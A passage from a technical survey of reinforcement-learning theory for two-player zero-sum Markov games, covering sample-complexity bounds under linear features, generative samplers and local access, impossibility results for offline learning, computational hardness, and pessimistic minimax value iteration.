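The functions $Q_w = r + \gamma\,\phi^\top w$ therefore contain the backup of anything, and Bellman completeness follows from the assumption about the game.

The learner picks $d$ representative state-action pairs whose feature vectors are linearly independent. In each of $K$ rounds, it calls the sampler $N$ times for each representative pair, averages the current value estimates of the next states, and solves $d$ linear equations for the new weights $w$. This is fitted Q-iteration with $n = dN$ samples per round, where $\sigma$ puts all its weight on the $d$ pairs and the fit passes exactly through the averages. The concentrability coefficient of such a $\sigma$ is usually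 infinite, so the bound of Perolat and colleagues would give no guarantee, but here the linear structure controls the error at unsampled pairs.

How accurately the learner can predict other moves depends on the representative pairs. Suppose there are two decks, and the two sampled moves draw from them with probabilities $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. To predict a move that always draws from the first deck, the learner must take three times the first move's average minus twice the second's, which can multiply the sampling errors by five. If each sampled move draws only from its own deck, the errors do not grow. Jia and colleagues assume a bound, written $\ell$ here, on this amplification.

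The basic algorithm needs about $d\ell^2/((1-\gamma)^7\varepsilon^2)$ samples. An average of $N$ values between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$ has an error of about $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt N)$, which extrapolation multiplies by $\ell$. Accumulation over the rounds multiplies the error by another $1/(1-\gamma)$, and so does acting on the final estimate. To reduce the total error to $\varepsilon$, $N$ must be about $\ell^2/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$. The algorithm draws fresh samples in each of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, which raises the sixth power to the seventh.

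An improved version reduces the count to

$$\frac{d\,\ell^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

(The abstract leaves out $\ell^2$, which is 25 in the example of the two decks.) The saving has two sources:

- **Variance reduction.** The learner estimates the next-state values of a reference function accurately once, and afterwards samples only the difference between the current estimate and the reference. The difference is smaller, so it takes fewer samples, and most rounds become cheap.
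- **Bounds from both sides.** The learner lowers each new estimate by a margin for error, so that it stays below what the maximiser's current policy guarantees. An estimate close to $V^*$ then implies a policy close to optimal, without the usual loss of $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the minimiser, the learner solves a second game with rewards $1 - r$ and the roles exchanged, which bounds the values from above.

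At $\gamma = 0.9$, with $d = 100$, $\ell = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the count falls from 100 billion to 100 million.

Cui and Yang (2020), in *Is Plug-in Solver Sample-Efficient for Feature-based Reinforcement Learning?*, obtained a sample complexity of $d/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ by estimating a model from the representative state-action pairs and solving it. They assume that these are anchor pairs, so the features of every other pair are a weighted average of theirs. This keeps the estimated probabilities from becoming negative, which could happen if the weights were, say, 3 and −2. For turn-based games, however, they guarantee only that the computed pair of policies has a value close to the equilibrium value, which does not bound the duality gap.

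The features have to be very accurate. If the true transition probabilities differ from a model of the assumed form by a total of up to $\xi$ at each state and action, while agreeing with it at the representative pairs, the error bound of Jia and colleagues increases by $2\xi/(1-\gamma)^2$, regardless of the number of samples. With $\xi = 0.01$, the increase is 2 at $\gamma = 0.9$, where values have a range of 10, and 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$, where they have a range of 100.

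Known features can also reveal much of the game. In the ten-stage game, actions lead to 11 different next states, counting the end of the game as a state, so at least 11 features are necessary. With exactly 11, all the wrong actions have the same feature vector, so a learner could identify the right action at every stage by comparing features, before making any queries.

### Whether to assume a sampler

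Sidford and colleagues call the generative sampler "a standard and natural assumption". It is easy to satisfy for board games and many computer games. Zhang, Kakade and colleagues defend it on theoretical grounds, because it lets researchers study how much data estimation needs separately from how hard exploration is. The distinction between $AB$ and $A+B$ came out of such a study, and it would have been harder to see if every sample count had included the data needed to reach states.

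In games with few enough states to list, the sampler also makes only a limited difference to the number of samples needed. Li and colleagues compare their result with V-learning, which learns from online play and needs about $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Their own algorithm needs fewer by a factor of $H^2$, or 100 in a game of ten steps. The sampler also lets it finish each step before moving to the preceding one, so its policies depend only on the current state, while V-learning's also depend on earlier play. The exponential number of samples in the ten-stage game therefore comes from playing at random, and a learner without a sampler can avoid it by exploring deliberately.

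The assumption is hardest to justify for physical systems. Nobody can put a car into the same skid a thousand times, at the same speed and on the same road surface, to try a different steering angle each time. A related problem arises only if the learner must learn from games against people, because a query has to specify both players' actions and a human opponent chooses their own. A learner with a simulator of the rules can choose both players' moves itself, and an equilibrium policy doesn't require a model of any particular opponent.

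Even in software, a sampler that accepts every state can be hard to build. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in $q^\pi$-realizable MDPs* (2022) points out that the set of states is often difficult to describe computationally. For example, most arrangements of pixels are not positions in a video game, and most settings of a physics engine's variables make objects overlap.

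Some work replaces the sampler with an assumption about the game. *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?* (2023) assumes that any fixed pair of policies visits every state within some number of steps, whatever the starting state. Long enough play then yields as many samples from each state as a call to a sampler would. The ten-stage game violates this assumption, because a maximiser who always makes the wrong first choice never reaches the second stage. Another substitute is a learned world model, a network trained to predict what the environment will do. Ding notes that its benefits depend critically on its accuracy. Random play of the ten-stage game would probably never reach the matching game, so a model trained on that play would be of no use there.

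### Returning only to states already visited

Local access falls between a full sampler and online play. The learner can query any action, but only in states it has already encountered. Many video games allow this through saved positions. *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* (Yin, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives single-agent algorithms for this kind of access and describes it as more practical than a sampler that requires a complete description of the states.

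In the ten-stage game, local access is as good as a full sampler. The learner tries all four actions at the first stage, which reveals the second, and continues the same way through the later stages. It still needs only 44 queries, against up to 209 steps in online play, because it never has to replay the early stages to return to a later one.

However, a saved position must allow fresh randomness. If the program also stores the state of its random number generator, the same action produces the same outcome every time, so repeating the query adds no information.

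*RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the one that analysed Minimax-FQI) extended local access to Markov games. Its algorithm finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed action. In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player independently plays its marginal of this distribution, the resulting strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If the coarse correlated equilibrium has an error of $\varepsilon$, these strategies have a duality gap of at most $2\varepsilon$.

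Each player has its own $d$ features, which depend only on the state and that player's action. When the other player's policy is fixed, the value of the player's actions must be nearly linear in these features. Representing a table exactly takes about $S\max(A,B)$ features instead of $SAB$. The assumption has to hold only for a certain class of opponent policies. This restriction matters because, as Fan and colleagues note, a game that satisfied the assumption exactly for all policies would essentially be tabular.

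For each player and step, the learner keeps a core set of states and actions. It measures how well the core set covers a new pair with feature vector $\phi$ by

$$\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{core set}} \phi_i \phi_i^\top.$$

If $\lambda = 0.1$ and the core set holds one pair, with features $(1,0)$, the measure is about 0.9 for another pair with the same features and 10 for a pair with features $(0,1)$. If the measure for any action in a state exceeds a threshold, the learner adds that state-action pair to the core set.

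The learner then works backwards through the steps, much as in the algorithm of Li and colleagues, but it queries only the pairs in the core sets and fits linear functions to the results. Whenever a query leads to a poorly covered state, the learner extends the core sets and starts again from the final step. The restarts must eventually stop because each core set can grow only to order $d$, up to logarithmic factors.

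Once a pass finishes without a restart, the learner plays its new policies from the starting state many times to check that they stay among well-covered states. An equilibrium must also account for players who deviate, and a deviation may lead play outside those states. So the learner computes an approximate best response for each player, plays it against the other's policy, and restarts if play leaves the well-covered states.

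For two players and a moderate number of states, the algorithm needs about $4d^2H^6\log S/\varepsilon^2$ queries. With ten steps, 50 features, a million states and an accuracy of one tenth of the range of values, that is about 140 billion queries, ignoring constant factors. Fan and colleagues also give a version for a full sampler. This version never has to restart and needs about 140 million queries. They conjecture that a better algorithm with local access could avoid the extra factor of 1,000.

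They also report that Dai and co-authors obtained a similar bound in 2024 for online play, where the learner can return only to the starting state. That bound has the same dependence on $\varepsilon$, $H$ and $S$ but grows with $d^5$ instead of $d^2$, which makes it about 500,000 times as large in this example. These are upper bounds, so they do not establish that online learners need that much more data. Part of the difference may come from the proofs.

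With neural networks, it is less clear what a core set should be. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) adapts the idea for single agents by using measures of uncertainty to decide which earlier states to revisit. The method needs a simulator only during training, whereas tree-search methods usually also need one during evaluation.

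## Impossibility proofs: what cannot be learned without coverage or a suitable function class

A convergence proof shows that a particular algorithm works under certain assumptions, but it takes an impossibility proof to show that no algorithm can work without them. The usual method is to find several games that look alike in the data but require different policies.

### Two games that the data cannot tell apart

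Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, need only two games, each lasting a single step. The maximiser picks the row and the minimiser the column:

$$\text{game 1: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{game 2: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

The games differ only at row two, column one. The dataset contains the other three cells in equal proportions and never this one.

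In game 1, column one has the lower payoff in both rows, so the minimiser plays it and the maximiser replies with row one. This equilibrium has value 0.25. In game 2, row two has the higher payoff in both columns, so the maximiser plays it and the minimiser replies with column two. This equilibrium has value 0.75. Each game's equilibrium is unique, and the data cover both equilibria.

Suppose an algorithm outputs a maximiser who plays row one with probability $p$ and a minimiser who plays column one with probability $q$. In game 1, the maximiser can get at least $0.5 - 0.25q$ by replying with row one, and the minimiser can hold the payoff to $0.25p$ with column one. In game 2, the maximiser can get $0.75 + 0.25q$ with row two, and the minimiser can hold the payoff to at most $0.75 - 0.25p$ with column two. Hence

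$$\text{gap}_1 \ge 0.5 - 0.25\,(p+q), \qquad \text{gap}_2 \ge 0.25\,(p+q), \qquad \text{gap}_1 + \text{gap}_2 \ge 0.5.$$

At least one of the duality gaps is therefore 0.25 or more. A larger dataset doesn't help, because it only repeats the same three numbers. Randomising doesn't help either, because the data, and therefore the output, have the same distribution in both games. The algorithm does best by mixing equally for both players, which gives a gap of exactly 0.25 in each game.

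Cui and Du note that the example also works for turn-based games. If the minimiser sees the row before choosing, the constant falls slightly, because the best output then has a gap of 2/9 in both games.

For a single agent, data that cover an optimal policy are enough to learn a good one, because the agent can ignore any action missing from the data. This reasoning fails in the two games, where the payoff at row two, column one decides which pair is the equilibrium, even though neither equilibrium uses that pair. The maximiser chooses row one in game 1 only because row two has a lower payoff against column one, and the minimiser chooses column two in game 2 only because column one has a higher payoff against row two.

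*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) independently presents a similar pair of games. Each game has three actions per player and payoffs between $-1$ and $1$, and the data contain only the two equilibrium cells. The two duality gaps then add up to at least 2. Cui and Du's example is more informative because its data are nearly sufficient.

### In what sense unilateral coverage is minimal

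Unilateral coverage requires data on every policy pair in which at least one player follows the equilibrium. In a one-step game with a pure equilibrium, these pairs fill one row and one column of the payoff matrix, or 199 of 10,000 cells when each player has 100 actions. If the equilibrium mixes over all actions, as in the matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(1,2)$ from the introduction, unilateral coverage requires data on every cell.

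In either game, Cui and Du's dataset lacks exactly one of the cells that unilateral coverage requires. Their theorem applies to all pairs of a one-step game and a data distribution in which at most one deterministic deviation from the equilibrium is missing. For the other deviations, the probability ratios must be at most $2A + 2B$. For every algorithm, some such pair leaves a gap of at least 0.25, however many samples there are. A guarantee for all games therefore needs data on every deviation, and algorithms exist that succeed under unilateral coverage.

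Cui and Du make the stronger claim that no weaker assumption permits learning an equilibrium. Taken literally, this is wrong. If the minimiser has only one action, unilateral coverage requires data on every policy of the maximiser, although data on an optimal policy would be enough. An assumption that requires only optimal-policy coverage in such games, and unilateral coverage in all others, is therefore weaker and still sufficient. Cui and Du acknowledge in a footnote that there may be other minimal assumptions, because some coverage assumptions are neither stronger nor weaker than each other.

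Zhong and colleagues give a lower bound that depends on how good the coverage is. They study games with rewards and transitions linear in $d$ known features $\phi$, and define the relative uncertainty of a dataset as the larger of

$$\sup_{\nu} \sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\mu^*,\nu}\sqrt{\phi_h^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi_h} \quad\text{and}\quad \sup_{\mu} \sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\nu^*}\sqrt{\phi_h^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi_h}, \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum_{\text{data}} \phi_h\phi_h^\top,$$

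for the equilibrium that makes it smallest. In a one-step game with a table of payoffs and a unique pure equilibrium, this is $1/\sqrt{1+n^*}$, where $n^*$ is the count of the rarest cell in the equilibrium row and column. It is 1 if one of those cells is missing and 0.1 if each appears at least 99 times and one exactly 99 times. Zhong and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a linear game and a large dataset for which the expected ratio of the duality gap to the relative uncertainty is at least a fixed constant. This is again a statement about the worst game.

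### Single-agent lower bounds apply to games

A Markov decision process is a zero-sum Markov game whose minimiser has one action, and its duality gap is how far the agent's value falls below the optimum. Any algorithm for games therefore needs at least as many samples as the best single-agent algorithm, or as Cui and Du write, "Markov games inherit the lower bounds of MDP". But an algorithm that works for one agent may fail for two, as the pair of one-step games showed.

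The remaining lower bounds in this section all concern a single agent. They apply to zero-sum games without any further argument.

### Coverage is partly a property of the game

A learner can easily fail if its data leaves out something important. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) proves that in some problems, even the best data distribution is not good enough.

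The proof uses trees of depth $H$, about $1/(1-\gamma)$, in which each of $A$ actions leads to a different branch. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$, except one, where the probability is $1/2 + \varepsilon$. Finding that leaf takes on the order of $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ samples, even for a learner that can explore. Because this learner knows the tree, it could reproduce any data distribution by exploring, so a learner with a fixed dataset can't do better.

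The function class is not to blame. Chen and Jiang give the learner the optimal $Q$ functions of all the trees in the family, and a companion class that contains all their backups. With two actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, the tree has depth 20 and about a million leaves, but the logarithm of the number of functions in the main class is only about 14. That logarithm is what matters in sample bounds. For fitted Q-iteration with a complete class, Chen and Jiang prove that about

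$$\frac{C\,\log|\mathcal{F}|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are enough for a loss of $\varepsilon$ times the largest possible value. In the tree, $C$ is the only factor that grows exponentially with the depth. A policy can reach any leaf with certainty, and every distribution gives some leaf a probability of at most $A^{-H}$, so the concentrability coefficient is at least $A^H$ whatever the data.

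Large state spaces don't always cause this problem. Suppose an agent moves among 100 hidden locations and sees a different camera image each time, drawn at random for its current location. The number of possible images is enormous, but Chen and Jiang prove that some mixture of policies produces data with a coefficient of at most the number of locations times the number of actions, which is 500 with five actions. In a game where each player has five actions, the same argument applied to joint actions gives a bound of 2,500.

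### Realizability is not enough, even with good coverage

The finite-sample proofs for fitted Q-iteration assume completeness or something close to it. In 2019 Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and a bounded concentrability coefficient are not enough without completeness. They couldn't prove this, but they showed why the usual methods of proof fail.

A family of exponentially many problems, a common tool for lower bounds in statistics, can't work here because a learner who knows the family can compute all its optimal $Q$ functions and their backups. The learner then has a complete pair of classes and needs a number of samples proportional only to the logarithm of the family's size. Small examples can't work either, because with few states and data on all of them, a learner can treat states as identical when every function in the class gives them the same values, and then solve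 the resulting small model.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* by using data on states that no policy can reach. A simplified example shows how such data can mislead. At the start, an agent either takes a safe payoff of 0.5 or enters a layer of $N$ positions, where it has no more choices. If it enters, it lands on a random position in one half of the layer, and no policy can reach the other half. The learner doesn't know which positions are in which half. Each position leads to one of three end states. $X$ pays 1, $Y$ pays 0, and the payoff of $Z$ depends on the version of the problem.

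| | Reachable half leads to | Unreachable half leads to | $Z$ pays | Every position is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | $X$ 60%, $Y$ 40% | $X$ 20%, $Y$ 30%, $Z$ 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Version 2 | $X$ 40%, $Y$ 60% | $X$ 40%, $Y$ 10%, $Z$ 50% | 0 | 0.4 |

The agent should enter in version 1 and take the safe payoff in version 2. The function class contains only the correct value function for each version, so it is realizable. Suppose a quarter of the data comes from each of the two starting choices, a quarter from the $N$ positions drawn uniformly, and a quarter from $X$ and $Y$. Then no policy visits any situation more than eight times as often as it appears in the data. The data needn't include the payoff of $Z$, because no policy can reach it.

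In both versions, averaged over the whole layer, 40 percent of the samples lead to $X$, 35 percent to $Y$ and 25 percent to $Z$. To tell the versions apart, the learner has to see some position at least twice, for example once when the agent enters it and once when a sample starts from it. Repeats are rare until the number of samples reaches about $\sqrt N$. With a trillion positions, the learner needs about a million samples to choose between two functions.

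Fitted Q-iteration returns the function it started from. If the current estimate gives $Z$ the value 0.8, the average target in the layer is $0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, and the best fit is the function for version 1. If the estimate gives $Z$ the value 0, the average is 0.4, and the best fit is the function for version 2. Completeness rules out this example because, in version 1, the backup of the function for version 2 is 0.6 on the reachable half and 0.2 on the other half, and neither function in the class has these values.

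The theorem of Foster and colleagues is stronger than this example in one respect, because it guarantees a loss of at least a fixed fraction of the largest possible value. For every $\gamma$ between 1/2 and 1 and every $S \ge 9$, they construct problems with at most $S$ states, two actions, a class of two functions and a concentrability coefficient of at most 16. The class contains the $Q$ function of every policy, which is a stronger condition than realizability. Any algorithm that uses fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ samples loses at least a constant times $1/(1-\gamma)$ on one of the problems. Because $S$ can be arbitrarily large, no sample bound independent of the number of states can hold under these assumptions.

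The impossibility depends heavily on how the learner can access the game. In the simplified example, a learner could find the payoff of $Z$ with a single query to a generative sampler, or in live play could enter the layer a hundred times and average the results. Foster and colleagues point out that approximate policy iteration succeeds under the conditions of their theorem when the learner has a sampler.

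One might object that real datasets do not contain unreachable states, since somebody had to reach them to record them. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for data that come from a mixture of policies. The number of samples is now at least of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\; 2^{C/32},\; 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\},$$

where $C \ge 64$ bounds the concentrability coefficient. The proof uses states that are common in the data at some time steps and out of reach at others. This is a weaker result in practice. At $C = 64$ the middle term is only 4, and for the bound to reach a million, $C$ has to be about 640. It leaves open whether realizability is enough when the data come from actual play and cover it closely.

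Neither theorem proves that completeness is necessary, because another assumption might replace it. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022), Xie and Jiang's algorithm needs only a realizable value function, but it requires a condition on the data even stronger than coverage of all policies. The results of Foster and colleagues imply that unilateral coverage and realizability together are not enough for games, since the data in their problems already cover every policy.

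### When a sampler still needs exponentially many queries

A generative sampler removes the problem of missing data, but the learner must still choose what to query. Whether a number of queries polynomial in $d$ and $H$ suffices depends on how accurately, and in what sense, the features describe the values.

#### Features that fit approximately

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, assume that for every policy and every step, some linear function of the features is within $\delta$ of the policy's $Q$ function at every state and action. There are two actions, everything is deterministic, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The learner even knows all the transitions. They prove that an algorithm that comes within 1/2 of the optimum with probability 0.9 needs at least of order

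$$\min\big\{S,\; 2^H,\; e^{d\delta^2/16}\big\}$$

trajectories. The bound is exponential in $H$ once $\delta$ is at least of order $\sqrt{H/d}$.

The problem is again a tree with a reward of 1 at a single leaf. Each state gets a random feature vector of length about 1. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so if the weights are the right state's feature vector, their inner product with a state's features is about 1 at the right state and within $\delta$ of 0 at every other state. The features can therefore represent the values accurately, but only a learner who already knows the right state can find the weights. For $H = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, about 111,000 features are enough for the exponential term to reach $2^{100}$.

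This is consistent with the error-propagation proofs, in which small regression errors lead to a bounded loss. A good linear fit exists here, but a regression on sampled states need not find it, and its error elsewhere can be larger by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) report in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that polynomially many queries suffice for a loss of order $\sqrt d\,\delta$. In the example, $\sqrt d\,\delta$ is about 33, far more than the total reward of 1.

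The lower bound also depends on how the approximation error is measured. Du and colleagues get the same bound if each transition probability is individually within $\delta$ of a linear form, but polynomially many samples are enough if the errors are small when summed over all next states, as in the analysis of Jia and colleagues. Du and colleagues also show that if only the optimal policy is represented, the learner can need on the order of $\min\{2^H, 2^d\}$ trajectories, even when a linear rule picks the best action in every state by a clear margin.

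#### Features that fit exactly, but only at the optimum

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári remove the approximation error. They assume that the optimal $Q$ function is exactly $\phi^\top\theta^*$ at every state and action, with rewards between 0 and 1. The planner knows the states, actions and features and may query the sampler anywhere. To guarantee a loss of at most 9/128 from every state, it still needs at least

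$$\min\big\{e^{\Omega(d)},\; \Omega(2^H)\big\}$$

queries in the worst case, where $\Omega$ hides constants.

In the construction, one secret action is best in every state. At the last stage its advantage is exponentially small, and noise in the rewards hides it. The advantage grows by a constant factor with each step back towards the start, where it is at least 1/4. The planner can find the action either by trying very many actions or by averaging very many noisy rewards at the last stage.

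Only the last rewards in the construction are random. An earlier result of Wen and Van Roy shows that if these were deterministic too, a learner would choose suboptimally in at most $d$ episodes. The construction also needs a number of actions exponential in $d$. This number is about $e^{(d-1)/128}$ at the setting that gives the bound above, and reaches a million at roughly 1,770 features. Weisz and colleagues also prove that least-squares value iteration, a form of fitted value iteration, succeeds with about $H^5 d^{H+1}/\delta^2$ queries, where $\delta$ is now the permitted loss. That many queries is practical for three steps, but hardly for ten.

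Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, showed that far fewer actions are enough for an exponential bound. With at least $\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/2})$ actions, the number of queries is at least

$$2^{\Omega(\min(d^{1/4},\,H^{1/2}))}.$$

For 10,000 features and 100 steps, this takes only ten actions. The transitions are deterministic. The bound holds if the optimal $V$ is linear, the optimal $Q$ is linear, or both are linear on the states reachable from the start.

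When the number of actions $A$ is fixed, polynomially many queries can be enough. Weisz and colleagues give an algorithm whose number of queries is polynomial in $(dH/\delta)^A$. It works whenever the optimal $V$ is linear, but if only the optimal $Q$ is linear, it also requires deterministic transitions. If both functions are linear on the entire state space and the learner has all the features in advance, a 2021 algorithm by Du and co-authors needs polynomially many samples for any number of actions. So the difficulty comes partly from not knowing which states are reachable.

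### Enough samples, but too much computation

The bounds so far are on the number of samples. They hold even for learners with unlimited computing power and don't depend on any unproved conjecture. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) studies how long a computer needs to find a good policy in a case where polynomially many samples suffice. Transitions are deterministic, rewards are random, there are two actions, the horizon is of order $d$, and both optimal value functions are exactly linear in $d$ known features. The algorithm may query any state and action.

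They prove that, unless NP equals RP, no randomised algorithm running in time polynomial in $d$ can find a policy within 1/4 of the optimum with error probability 1/10. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. RP contains those that a polynomial-time randomised algorithm can solve when it may wrongly answer "no" but never wrongly answers "yes". Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ.

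The proof turns 3-SAT into a decision process. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $v$ variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause involves three variables. Each state of the process is an assignment. The learner sees a clause that the assignment violates and has to flip one of the clause's variables. Any solution differs from the current assignment in at least one of these three variables, so at least one flip leads closer to it. Reaching the solution gives a large reward. Running out of time gives a reward with such a small probability that a polynomial-time learner will almost certainly see only zeros. A learner that finds a good policy has therefore solved the 3-SAT problem. Each choice among three variables can be replaced with a depth-two tree of choices between two actions.

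If the rewards were not random, an algorithm could solve such problems in time of order $dH$. The hardness also disappears under stronger assumptions about the game, such as that its transitions are linear in known features.

Several stronger results assumed the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that for some $c > 0$ no randomised algorithm decides 3-SAT in time $2^{cv}$. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that, as Aaronson (2026) describes it, takes time roughly $\exp(v/\sqrt{\log v})$. For large $v$ this is faster than $2^{cv}$ for every $c > 0$, so the randomised version is false too. The results that relied on it include the exponential bounds in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) and one of two theorems in *Computational Hardness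 of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025), which assumes linear values for all policies in a given set.

| Result | Conclusion | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues, 2022 | No algorithm polynomial in $d$, two actions | NP differs from RP | Stands |
| Kane and colleagues, 2022 | No algorithm with time $d^{O(\log d/\log\log d)}$, two actions | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
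| Kane and colleagues, 2023 | No algorithm with time $\exp(\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/4}))$ up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, three actions | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
| Kane and colleagues, 2023 | No algorithm with time $\exp(\sqrt H)$ up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, if $d \ge H^{\log H}$ | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
| *Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, 2025 | NP-hard to come within 0.05 of the optimum, greedy policies | NP differs from P, for the conclusion that no polynomial-time algorithm exists | Stands |
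| *Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, 2025 | Hardness for softmax policies | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |

The refutation doesn't provide a fast learning algorithm, and the reductions from 3-SAT remain correct. The 2022 reduction shows that a learner with running time $d^{O(\log d/\log\log d)}$ would solve 3-SAT formulas with at most one solution in time $2^{O(v/\log v)}$. For large $v$, that is still faster than the algorithm Aaronson describes. The 2022 bound would therefore hold under the weaker hypothesis that no randomised algorithm solves these formulas in that time. The 2023 bounds ignore logarithmic factors in the exponent, so a similar change of hypothesis could probably restore them in much the same form.

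## Proofs for fixed datasets with weaker coverage

In 2022 two groups independently gave algorithms that learn from data covering an equilibrium and the deviations from it. This requirement is far weaker than the uniform coverage that the error-propagation proofs assume. But if a dataset lacks even one of these deviations, there may be no algorithm that can learn the game from it, however large the dataset is.

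### Pessimism for one player and for two

Cui and Du place unilateral coverage between uniform coverage and single-policy coverage. Uniform coverage requires data on every joint action in every state, while single-policy coverage requires data only on what happens when both players follow the equilibrium. In a one-step game with 100 actions per player and a pure equilibrium, uniform coverage requires all 10,000 joint actions, unilateral coverage requires 199, and single-policy coverage requires one.

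The lowest level of coverage is enough for a single agent if it is pessimistic. Suppose it has 100 actions, each with a reward of 0 or 1. The data contain 10,000 trials of the best action, with an average reward of 0.6, and one trial of each of the others, which have an expected reward of 0.4. About 40 of those single trials gave a reward of 1, so a learner that picks the action with the highest average picks one of the worse actions. A pessimistic learner first subtracts from each average a margin $u(a)$ that shrinks as the number of trials $N$ grows, for example $2/\sqrt N$. The best action then scores 0.58 and the others at most $-1$.

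If every estimate $\hat v(a)$ is within $u(a)$ of the true value $v(a)$, the chosen action $\hat a$ satisfies

$$v(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat v(\hat a) - u(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat v(a^*) - u(a^*) \;\ge\; v(a^*) - 2u(a^*).$$

Only the margin of the best action $a^*$ remains at the end, so the data may be arbitrarily poor on all the others.

In a matrix game, the maximiser can subtract a margin from every cell. Let $M$ be the true payoff matrix with value $v^*$, $L$ the matrix of lowered estimates, and $(\hat\mu,\nu')$ an equilibrium of $L$. With $\mu M\nu$ for the expected payoff,

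$$\min_\nu \hat\mu M\nu \;\ge\; \hat\mu L\nu' \;\ge\; \mu^* L\nu' \;\ge\; \mu^* M\nu' - 2\,\mu^* u\,\nu' \;\ge\; v^* - 2\,\mu^* u\,\nu'.$$

The first step holds because $L$ is nowhere above $M$, and the second because $\hat\mu$ is a best response to $\nu'$ in $L$. The maximiser's loss is therefore at most twice the average margin under $\mu^*$ and $\nu'$, where $\mu^*$ is its equilibrium strategy. Since $\nu'$ depends on the noise in the data, nobody can predict it, so the data have to cover $\mu^*$ against every reply. For the minimiser, the same argument with margins added instead of subtracted requires coverage of $\nu^*$ against every strategy of the maximiser. The two requirements together are called unilateral coverage.

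### Pessimistic minimax value iteration

Zhong and colleagues turn this argument into a form of fitted value iteration for finite-horizon games. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and both rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features $\phi(s,a,b)$ of length at most 1. From $n$ recorded episodes, the algorithm computes a lower value function $\underline V_h$ and an upper one $\overline V_h$, both zero after the last step. It works backwards from $h = H$ to $h = 1$ and does the following at each step:

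1. It fits the lower estimate by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights. With sums over the samples from step $h$, the weights are
$$\underline w_h = \Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_i \phi_i\,\big(r_i + \underline V_{h+1}(s'_i)\big), \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top .$$
The upper weights $\overline w_h$ come from the same formula with $\overline V_{h+1}$.
2. It subtracts a margin from one fit and adds it to the other:
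$$\underline Q_h = \phi^\top \underline w_h - \beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}, \qquad \overline Q_h = \phi^\top \overline w_h + \beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}.$$
It then cuts both off at 0 and $H-h+1$, the smallest and largest possible values.
3. It solves two matrix games in each state it needs. The game with payoffs $\underline Q_h$ has an equilibrium $(\hat\mu_h,\nu'_h)$, and its value is $\underline V_h$. The game with payoffs $\overline Q_h$ has an equilibrium $(\mu'_h,\hat\nu_h)$, and its value is $\overline V_h$.

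The algorithm outputs $\hat\mu$ from the lower games and $\hat\nu$ from the upper games, and discards $\nu'$ and $\mu'$. Both estimates are pessimistic, because a low estimate is cautious for the maximizing player and a high one is cautious for the minimizing player.

A three-by-three game from Zhong and colleagues shows why the missing cells don't matter. Its rows are $(0.5, -1, 0)$, $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, -1, 0)$, and its equilibrium is the middle cell. Suppose the data cover the middle row and column so well that their margins are negligible, but contain none of the four corners. The corners are then $-1$ in the lower matrix and $1$ in the upper matrix. The maximiser still prefers the middle row in the lower matrix, and the minimiser still prefers the middle column in the upper matrix, so both matrices have value 0.

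The computation is manageable because the algorithm has to solve matrix games only at states that occur in the data or in later play. For 10,000 episodes of ten steps each, it solves about 180,000 linear programs during learning.

Zhong and colleagues prove that with high probability, for large enough $n$,

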